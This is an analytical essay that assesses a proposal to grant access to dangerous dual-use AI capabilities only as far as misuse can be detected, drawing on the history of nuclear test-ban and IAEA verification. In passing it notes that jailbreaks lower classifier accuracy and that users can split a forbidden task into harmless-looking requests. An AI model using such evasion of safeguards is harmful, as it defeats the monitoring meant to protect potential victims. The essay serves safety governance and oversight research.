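# Tying access to dangerous AI capabilities to the reach of monitoring, judged by the record of arms control verification

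## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Some abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are dual-use, meaning they are about equally useful for protection and attack. Companies and governments focus most on hacking and biology. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who want to exploit them. A model that can guide laboratory work on a virus could help someone make a vaccine or start an epidemic. Developers of such models have to decide who may use them and how freely.

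One proposed rule would give people access to a dangerous AI capability only as far as somebody could detect its misuse in time to act. The reasoning is familiar from arms control, where governments have argued for more than sixty years about how well they must be able to detect cheating before they sign a treaty. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress on missile reductions, defines monitoring as collecting data, and verification as assessing the data and deciding what they signify and what response they call for. A company is monitoring when it logs what its users type, and verifying when it decides that one of them is preparing an attack. The reach of monitoring means which violations the data can reveal, down to what size, how soon, and in which places.

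### Two forms of the rule

The strict form of the rule allows no access until the provider can verify that nobody misuses the capability. That would require proving that something has not happened, which no amount of monitoring can do. The workable form allows access only to the extent that monitoring would catch significant misuse soon enough for a response.

Arms controllers faced the same demand during the Cold War. In *Verification* (1985), a book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Allan Krass described a "metaphysical" school of American critics who wanted the Soviet Union to prove the absence of any violation. Their favourite saying was that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence of anything. Lowenthal reported that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied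 an unattainable absolute. They preferred to grade their confidence that verification was adequate, from high to very low.

Even the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the most intrusive treaty of the period, would have failed the strict test. It abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles and sent each side's inspectors onto the other's territory. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior arms control adviser, conceded to the Senate on 28 January 1988 that the Soviets might still hide a few missiles. "No verification regime could provide such assurance," he said, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988).

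An AI provider is in a worse position than those inspectors, because a missile has to be kept somewhere, while a user can copy an answer by hand and act on it a year later in another country. The strict rule would therefore deny a capable model to a hospital's security team as well as to the gang extorting the hospital. It would prohibit every open-weight model (one whose trained parameters people can download and run themselves) that poses any danger. If it were applied equally to other sources of dangerous information, it would also prohibit good microbiology textbooks.

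Strictness has some merit where a single misuse could kill a great many people. Krass treated the risk of a violation as its chance of success multiplied by the damage it would do, so even an unlikely violation may be intolerable. But this is a reason to set the threshold for "significant" misuse very low, perhaps at one case, while still keeping the workable rule.

### Adequate and effective verification

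The workable form of the proposal borrows a standard that American governments had used since their first strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, known as SALT. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations called it adequate verification. A treaty met the standard if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond effectively. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, defended the standard by describing what he called a double bind, in which any cheating would be either too small to matter or large enough to be seen. When a senator who disliked the word "adequately" asked how Mrs Brown would feel about a husband who was adequately faithful, Brown answered that "it would depend upon the alternative offered". The alternative to an imperfect standard was no treaty at all, and with AI it is that defenders go without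 the dangerous capabilities.

The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". In the review *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister, a former Senate staff member, quotes Nitze's definition from the INF hearings. Verification was effective if, when the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States would detect it in time to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Before those hearings, Krass had dismissed the change of adjective as little more than symbolism, and the two definitions are almost the same. But Nitze's last clause matters for AI because it makes the success of a response depend on whether the violator keeps the gain. If a user already has a working exploit (a program that uses a flaw to break in), a company can close the account promptly and the user will still have the exploit.

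Why did Nitze think that a treaty under which missiles might stay hidden met the standard? The explanation is in Nitze (1987), in *Beyond the Summit*, a speech to the National Press Club. A secret missile force would need flight tests, trained crews and bases, all of which the United States could detect, and without them the missiles would lose their military value. Inspection "anytime, anywhere" might have offered more, but Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University, had put a number on this kind of argument. A new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American intelligence had a fair chance of seeing every stage but research. Even at a chance of one in two per stage, the probability that all four visible stages escape is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5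 × 0.5, or about 0.06. (The sum assumes that the four chances are independent, which a government with a talent for concealment would spoil.)

Misuse of AI may give the provider far fewer stages to detect. A biological attack still takes materials, a laboratory and time, but the provider sees none of these. A computer break-in may take only the model's answer and an internet connection, and with one visible stage the same detector misses half the cases. Brown's double bind is also weaker here, because it relied on both arsenals being so large that a few extra missiles changed nothing, whereas a single pathogen in the wrong hands could matter a great deal.

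The INF Treaty's verification record is good, with one exception. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, and Hafemeister attributed the six violations the United States listed mostly to sloppiness and procedural disputes. In early 1990, however, the East German government announced that it was scrapping SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty required the Soviets to eliminate. This was how Washington learned that three Eastern European states held a total of 72 such missiles. American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. Two years later, Secretary of State James Baker widened the verification standard for the next treaty to include detecting patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. The wider standard is useful to AI companies because when a user splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking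 pieces, the violation is visible only in the pattern of requests.

### What "verified" means for an AI service

A company that offers a capability to "verified" users may mean that it checks who they are, what they ask, or what they later do with the answers.

Checks on identity and purpose happen before access begins. They let the provider hold someone responsible, and they keep out people who will not show a passport or name an employer. They do not show what the person does afterwards, and someone who steals an approved account can use it without being checked.

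Requests are easier to watch because they pass through the provider's own servers. Classifiers, smaller automated systems that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless, can check all of them. But the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A request to find flaws in server software looks the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an intruder. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the same difficulty in biology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions people let it shape.

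A provider mostly cannot see how an answer is later used, and hears of it from victims, police or security researchers, if at all. Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss a related case in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in which one state gives another AI chips or access to AI systems. They expect misuse by the recipient to remain the crucial limit on such deals even after years of work on verification, so the giver has to judge the risk tolerable. The access rule is meant to prevent harm from later use, but the provider's monitoring covers identity and requests. Much of what is called verification in AI is an inference about later use from who the users are and what they request.

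### Staged release, structured access and if-then commitments

Restricted release predates current worries about dangerous AI capabilities. In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This practice became known as staged release. The stages gave OpenAI time to look for trouble with a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. But the public received the parameters themselves at every stage, so OpenAI could neither monitor the copies nor recall them. GPT-2 is now obsolete, but releasing a model's parameters still has this weakness.

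*Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) named an arrangement in which the developer keeps the system and lets people use it at arm's length, preferably through a cloud service. The developer must restrict what users can do, and users must be unable to escape the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the system. This was an emerging practice in 2022 and is now the usual way to use a leading model. It also makes monitoring possible, since a provider can log, block and cut off only what runs on machines it controls. Vetted access, a later refinement, adds a tier with looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

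Neither arrangement specifies when precautions become necessary. Companies now handle that with if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and development or release waits until they are. In its worked example, the tripwire, or capability that triggers the precautions, is the ability to give a malicious actor advice that leads to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the parameters. Nobody can run the ideal test for this ability, which would have novices build the weapon, so developers use easier tests and leave a margin by adding safeguards when a model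 comes near that threshold. By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks of this type.

If-then commitments and the access rule only partly overlap. Under the Carnegie example, safeguards must keep attackers from getting the advice. The access rule could accept a safeguard that lets some attackers through, provided that somebody catches them before they benefit. This makes the access rule more permissive for hacking, where a victim can sometimes repair a flaw in time, but the two tests are nearly the same for a pathogen.

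### Who has compared AI with arms control

Existing comparisons mostly concern treaties. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification system of each type, though weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. The INF system is among the strongest, so Baker evidently does not count the SS-23s as a major failure. Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, checking rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips could become about as hard as tasks that nuclear inspectors have managed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers, and deliberately exclude smaller-scale activity. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on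 data centres within a few years if they tried hard, but are pessimistic about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

Others concentrate on the politics. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, used historical cases to ask when limits on military AI might succeed. Daley imagines an American-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs and warns of a loop: governments that fear spying restrict monitors' access, the restrictions leave doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more access. Shaw and colleagues come closest to the access rule, because they treat laboratories' release decisions as a matter for arms control and want restraint before a capability spreads. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, reports that Anthropic is urging its rivals towards an arms control regime. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence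 Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control entirely.

A treaty monitor watches a few governments that have secrets to protect and large, power-hungry buildings that are hard to hide, whereas an AI provider has to watch many customers, any of whom might do harm from home. But the provider needs no treaty to read its own logs, and it can cut a customer off in seconds. Unlike nuclear inspectors, though, it has a conflict of interest, because its revenue comes from the customers it monitors.

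### Five questions

Ten cases, five from nuclear and biological arms control and five from AI, can test the workable rule, and five questions make them comparable.

1. What do the monitors count? It is rarely the harm itself. Lowenthal noted that SALT I limited missile launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because of what monitoring could and could not do. An AI provider might count users, requests or blocked answers, and each stands at some distance from an attack.

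2. How small a violation can they see? The smallest one that a system finds with a stated probability is its detection threshold. Krass cites a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives that would have tolerated secret output of about one per cent of the American stockpile a year. Strategically that was a trifle, yet it was enough for at least 1,000 weapons, and Brown doubted that any president could defend it in public. A lower threshold has its own price in false alarms, signals of a violation where there was none.

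3. How soon do they see it? Daley remarks that a regime which finds a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model provides information and no warning. For an AI service the alert may come before the answer, after it, or after the attack.

4. Who checks, and may they look where nobody has declared anything? A declared site or activity is one that a party has reported to the inspectors. Baker found that nuclear inspections designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. An AI provider sees its own service, and sees nothing of a rival's model or a stolen copy.

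5. What can anyone do about a violation once they have found it? Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gain. An article in *Foreign Affairs* the following January, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes, made the point in six words: "Yet detecting violations is not enough." An AI provider can refuse an answer, close an account or warn a victim. It can also withdraw a hosted model from everyone, as happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it cannot withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

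## The nuclear test ban and what seismometers could detect

The first of the ten cases is the attempt to ban nuclear tests. A government that wants a new type of warhead generally has to explode one to be sure it works, so a ban on explosions slows the development of weapons without anyone having to count them. It also stops radioactive fallout, the first reason people gave for a ban in the 1950s. The effort produced three main treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, but it has never entered into force.

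Monitors of nuclear tests mostly record vibrations. Sound, radio waves and radioactive debris reveal an explosion in the air. If engineers bury the bomb deep enough to trap the debris, monitors can detect little except the shaking of the ground, which also happens often from natural causes. They have to detect the signal, locate its source and decide whether the source was a bomb. Under the 1974 treaty, they also had to measure the yield, or energy, of the explosion.

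### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, classed over 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes by location alone, because they were too deep or in an implausible spot for a test. The deepest nuclear explosion up to then had been about 2.5 kilometres down, and hardly anyone had drilled below 10 kilometres. An event that analysts can confidently place below 15 kilometres is therefore an earthquake.

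Seismologists distinguish shallow earthquakes from explosions by how each moves rock. A bomb pushes outward on all sides at once. In an earthquake, two blocks of the crust slip past each other along a fault, pushing the surrounding rock in some directions and pulling it in others. In 1958 the only accepted test based on this difference was the direction of the first motion. The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, is a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. An explosion's P-wave should lift the ground first at every distant station, while an earthquake's should lift it at some stations and drop it at others. But the wave often grows out of the background noise so gradually that nobody can tell which way the trace first moved. Western experts also pointed out that switching a few wires at a station would make it record an upward motion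 as a downward one, so they refused to rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion.

A better method compares two kinds of wave. Seismologists calculate a body-wave magnitude from the P-wave and a surface-wave magnitude from the slower waves that travel along the ground. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit more means a wave ten times as large. A bomb makes weak surface waves for the size of its P-wave. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early negotiations, gives the example of an underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands with a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, where an earthquake with the same P-wave would have had about 6.1. In Nevada the average difference was 0.8 units, which means the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large. Using this comparison along with the depth and location of events,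 seismologists could eventually tell explosions from earthquakes in practically all cases above magnitude 4.5, but they developed the method too late for the negotiations that needed it.

### From the Geneva experts to the quarrel over inspections

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958, at the Conference of Experts, to work out whether anyone could police a test ban. They had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the previous September. Harold Brown, a young physicist who later became US defense secretary, and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take some 650 stations. The Soviet delegation rejected that number but accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 stations, which would identify 90 per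 cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. The experts did not settle who would order a visit. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

The agreement held for a little over four months. In October 1958 the United States exploded a series of bombs under Nevada, named Hardtack II, and in January its negotiators told the Soviets that, given the results, the 170 posts would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that every year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Only two of the eight Hardtack II explosions had produced enough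 seismic data to judge by. Still, James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. In the department's record of a later meeting of the same officials, the physicist Robert Bacher warned that seismology was largely in its infancy. He was right, and by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of earthquakes Romney had put at 100 to 500 a year was approximately zero.

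Then Albert Latter, also of RAND, showed in theory how a country could evade a test ban. If a bomb explodes in a large enough underground cavity, the pressure on the walls stays so low that the rock springs back instead of crushing, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this method, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, the physicist who presented the theory with Latter, recalled that the Soviet delegates "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They were outraged that a country supposedly seeking a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

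The theory was sound, but the cavity was difficult to make. When American researchers planned one for a test of just 100 tons, they allowed a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment later estimated that decoupling could weaken slow vibrations by a factor of up to 70, but fast ones by a factor of only 7 to 10. It thought secret decoupling was infeasible above 10 kilotons, possible in salt between about 1 and 10 kilotons, and possible in other rocks below about 1 kiloton.

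After Latter's theory, detection thresholds had to account for attempts to hide a test. By 1988, stations outside the Soviet Union could identify an ordinary one-kiloton explosion, but the study considered them reliable only above 10 kilotons because it assumed the tester was trying to evade detection. AI companies have the same gap between how well a classifier catches ordinary harmful requests and how well it catches requests that use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The access rule has to be based on how well the classifier does against jailbreaks.

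Since everyone expected so many doubtful events, the number of inspections became the main dispute. In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets, who saw inspection as a cover for spying, offered three. By the winter of 1962–63 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten and Khrushchev was offering two or three. Inspectors might also have gone to the wrong place. The Soviets had proposed to open 200 square kilometres around the spot where seismologists placed an event. But when the United States exploded a three-kiloton bomb in a New Mexico salt dome in December 1961, the estimated position was so far off that the real site lay outside such an area. The estimated depth was about 130 kilometres, although the bomb had been only 350 metres down, so seismologists would have taken it for an earthquake.

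Kennedy and Khrushchev were negotiating over on-site inspections of earthquakes that seismologists would soon be able to identify remotely. Richards and Zavales calculate that the 170 posts, which were never built, would have detected events down to about magnitude 3, roughly ten times better than the United States was demanding. But better seismology might not have produced a full ban in 1963. Congress probably lacked the votes for one even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. A 1962 Pentagon review led by Paul Nitze, whose definition of effective verification came 25 years later, found that the Soviets could study most of the important principles of weapon design in tests too small for the proposed network to detect.

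### A ban drawn to fit the instruments

While the diplomats argued, the three nuclear powers had voluntarily stopped testing. On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union ended its moratorium and began its largest series of tests. The US Atomic Energy Commission was soon listing the explosions by date, but monitoring had missed the preparations, which had evidently been under way for some time. An American panel concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The American laboratories, which had not even had permission to buy cable, had little ready and managed one small underground test two weeks later.

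In April 1959, Eisenhower had tried to get around the inspection dispute by proposing a treaty that covered only "policeable tests", those in the lower atmosphere and the ocean. Khrushchev refused at the time, but in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, he accepted a similar ban that also covered space. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty has five short articles and does not mention verification. Each party would rely on national technical means, the instruments it could operate without entering the other's territory. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the tester's border.

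Fallout dropped sharply after the treaty, and even France and China, which had refused to sign, eventually moved their tests underground. But weapons development continued. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that an extensive programme of underground tests went on. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales see no sign that the treaty constrained the superpowers' weapons.

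The 1963 treaty banned the nuclear tests that monitors could detect and allowed the rest, whereas the access rule for AI allows a capability only where monitors can detect its misuse. A company that forbids only what its classifiers can recognise is following the treaty's approach, and should expect the users it worries about to switch to uses the classifiers can't recognise, as the treaty's signatories moved their tests underground.

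### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The 1974 treaty finally limited underground tests, but the limit was far above the smallest tests seismometers could detect. The negotiators left the number to their leaders, who chose 150 kilotons. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls expecting a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons. Nobody doubted that monitors would notice a test above 150 kilotons, but it was unclear whether they could measure its yield.

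Seismologists estimate yield by comparing an explosion's magnitude with those of earlier explosions whose yield they know. For a long time the Americans had only their own tests and a few French ones to compare with, and the rock under Nevada is unusual. It is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the P-wave. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the wave strongly. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the formulas that specialists later settled on, with the yield Y in kilotons:

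Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(Y)

A lawful Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. Putting that magnitude into the Nevada formula gives (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67 for the logarithm of the yield, or about 470 kilotons. Slightly different constants in a National Academies text give 420 kilotons, and a simpler version that keeps the Soviet slope but lowers the constant to 4.05 gives about 510. By any of these estimates, a test that complied with the treaty appears to be about three times the limit.

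An early clue came in 1960, when the Soviets reported that 660 tons of TNT they had exploded underground in Kirgizia made waves as strong as a five-kiloton bomb would make under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter did not believe the report because the Soviets had supplied no confirming details. Khalturin and colleagues find it understandable, given what seismologists now know about the two regions.

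By the 1980s the American government was subtracting a correction for the difference in geology, and had raised it several times. The argument was over its exact size. Because the scale is logarithmic, small changes matter a great deal. If the correction is 0.05 units too small, a 150-kiloton test would be estimated at about 175 kilotons. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Evernden and Marsh blamed neglect of the geology for overestimates of Soviet yields and incorrect claims of cheating.

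The Office of Technology Assessment also thought that the Soviets had complied. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 came out above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, but so did about as many American ones. A country that tests right up to a limit will always have some tests that measure slightly over it. The study's estimates for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 averaged 153 kilotons from P-waves alone and 150 when surface waves were included. Lawrence Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, had also concluded from its own statistics that the Soviets had complied. The largest Soviet yields did rise markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, which supported the administration's suspicions, but this may only mean that the Soviets had moved their big tests from the Arctic to the Kazakh site.

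The official estimate of the error in measuring Soviet yields was a factor of two, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lay between half and double the measured one. If that error is random, a 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of measuring below 150 kilotons, and the chance that every test in a series does so falls with each further test. A government cannot choose which way a random error falls, so the study denied that the margin left room for cheating. Combining methods also reduces random error. Three independent measurements, each good to a factor of two, together give a factor of about 1.5. But a bias such as the one between Nevada and Kazakhstan shifts every test the same way, so repetition does not reduce it, and a government that knows of it can exploit it. Similarly, if a company screens requests with several classifiers trained on the same examples, they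 may all miss the same requests, and adding more classifiers trained on those examples would not fix this.

The bias can be corrected by calibration, which means measuring at least one explosion at the foreign site by an independent method. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of geological data and calibration shots, but only after ratification, and the US Senate would not ratify it, partly because of doubts about measurement. The Reagan administration wanted its own engineers at every Soviet test above 50 kilotons to measure the yield with a system named CORRTEX. They would lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismometers could do as well at a calibrated site, and that CORRTEX could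 not help find a secret test elsewhere.

In August and September 1988 the two governments carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each used this kind of method to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, also estimated the Soviet explosion's yield from recordings at four seismic stations within 750 kilometres. They used a wave that travels through the crust and so largely avoids the hot rock deep under Nevada. The Nevada formula for that wave gave 118 kilotons, well within the treaty's limit. The experiment also gave the Americans a Soviet explosion with an independently measured yield, which they had lacked. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the two sides had agreed new rules for on-site measurement. Before ratifying the treaty, both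 countries had observed its limit for more than 14 years.

The study for Congress had also proposed lowering the limit in stages. The two countries could begin by banning tests above 10 kilotons, which monitors could already police, but build a network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons and reduce the limit as they learned what the network could do. Past experience supported the plan, since Richards and Zavales report that the greatest improvements in monitoring came from watching actual weapons tests after 1963 rather than from the negotiations. Staged release follows the same logic, except that it uses experience to widen access rather than to tighten a ban.

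### The comprehensive treaty and its network

Governments skipped the intermediate steps and in 1996 opened for signature a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring network, which combines seismometers with underwater microphones, detectors for very low-frequency sound, and samplers for radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO (2026), 307 of the planned 337 facilities are working. The designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT) anywhere on Earth, and the CTBTO now puts the threshold at about 500 tonnes.

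Some specialists had feared that mining would swamp the network with false alarms, since industrial countries use about five million tonnes of explosive a year. That much explosive should have produced hundreds of events above magnitude 4.5 according to the Semipalatinsk formula, but Khalturin and colleagues found about a hundred times fewer detectable blasts than it predicted. Mining engineers usually fire many small charges in sequence, which breaks rock well with little ground shaking.

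The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was under one kiloton and took place when many stations were still missing. *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* puts the seismic moment of the September 2017 test, a measure of the source's strength, at about nine times that of the test a year earlier. Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, but it may take weeks to seep out and is a poor guide to the explosion's size. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* found that gas readings after one North Korean test best fitted a yield of 5 to 8 kilotons, with a margin of error from 1 to 10. The six tests are good evidence that the network works, but they do not show that it would catch a government trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced its tests and carried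 them all out at one known site.

American officials raised the best-known false alarm. On 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a small event of about magnitude 3.5 near the Russian test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. There had been activity at the site, and officials told reporters they suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists soon placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres away, and in November the CIA accepted that it had not been a nuclear test. The signal was well below the size the network was meant to identify, so officials had relied on their existing suspicions to interpret it.

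The treaty addresses such doubts through on-site inspections. Any member may request one, and if 30 of the 51 states on the organization's council agree, inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, whether or not anyone has declared a test site there. But no inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires all 44 states on a list to ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. As under the 1974 treaty, states with doubts must ratify before they can use the best means of settling them.

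### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, replied the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on that date. Eleven days later, after the State Department's Christopher Yeaw had given a time and a magnitude of 2.75 for the alleged test, Floyd confirmed that there had been "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, sets the two statements side by side. They are compatible, because both events were far below the 500-tonne yield at which the network can identify a test, but the second would still have surprised anyone who had heard only the first.

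Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded the magnitude 2.75 signal. Khalturin and colleagues calculated the largest magnitude that a charge of a given size can produce in hard rock. By their formula, producing magnitude 2.75 takes at least about 3 tonnes of explosive. If a cavity weakened the signal tenfold, the minimum would be about 60 tonnes, and a seventyfold reduction would raise it to nearly 900. The recording is therefore consistent with anything from a modest quarry blast to a test of military interest, or with no explosion at all. The CTBTO said that it could not assess the cause with confidence from these data alone.

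Other evidence has done little to settle whether China conducted a test. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive in pictures of the test site. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, searched public seismic records and found no sign of an explosive test near the site, according to Michigan Public (2026). The seismologist Ben Dando told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), that nobody could yet confirm or deny a test. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. The suspicion about motive was plausible, because DiNanno had brought up President Trump's announcement about nuclear testing immediately before making the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear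 Test, Preparations*.

Seismic waves cross a continent in minutes, but the United States accused China more than five and a half years after the alleged test. If the test took place, China has long since benefited from it. The United States might have sought an inspection in those years if the treaty had been in force. Without it, the United States could only complain or test bombs of its own.

### Whether very small tests matter

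A committee of the US National Academies argued in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) that tests small enough to escape detection would gain a country little. It judged that Russia and China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy strategic warheads of a really new type, and that a country new to nuclear weapons would need such tests to trust a hydrogen bomb. Monitors would probably detect these tests even if the country tried to hide them. Countries could build simpler weapons with or without the treaty, and the United States could respond to those with designs it had already tested.

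This argument is strong for new strategic weapons but weaker for modifications to old ones, because the value of a small test depends on what the tester already knows. A country with a long record of tests can check a change to a familiar design at a yield from which a beginner would learn little. AI providers have a similar difficulty in deciding what counts as significant misuse, since a trained biologist who lacks one step may gain more from one answer than a novice gains from a hundred.

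Critics of the treaty object mainly to its unequal burden. Members of a congressional commission on nuclear strategy who opposed ratification wrote in 2009 that Russia, and possibly China, were apparently conducting low-yield tests, which they feared would help with battlefield weapons. The treaty does not define an explosion, and Lewis thinks that China and Russia may read it as permitting small nuclear chain reactions, while the United States takes the limit to be zero. The critics say a country with a looser reading could test at yields up to hundreds of tons. Most of that range is below the 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a test.

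## IAEA safeguards and the problem of undeclared sites

Seismometers can detect a nuclear weapon only when it explodes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, tries to detect a weapons programme earlier, while the government is still collecting the material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. Some plants that make fuel for power stations can also produce one of these materials. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards, and many exporters now require them before selling a reactor.

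### Eight kilograms and one month

The rules come from a 1972 model agreement, usually known as INFCIRC/153. Its stated aim, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors need not prove that missing material went into a bomb, because the agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". The IAEA's governing board can report a country to the UN Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that nothing has gone missing. This puts some of the burden of proof on the inspected country, as the strict form of the access rule would. But the board must consider how much assurance the inspections gave and let the country explain itself.

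The IAEA safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched below 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment before use in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. Some critics consider these amounts far too large, and *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for quantities about one-eighth as large.

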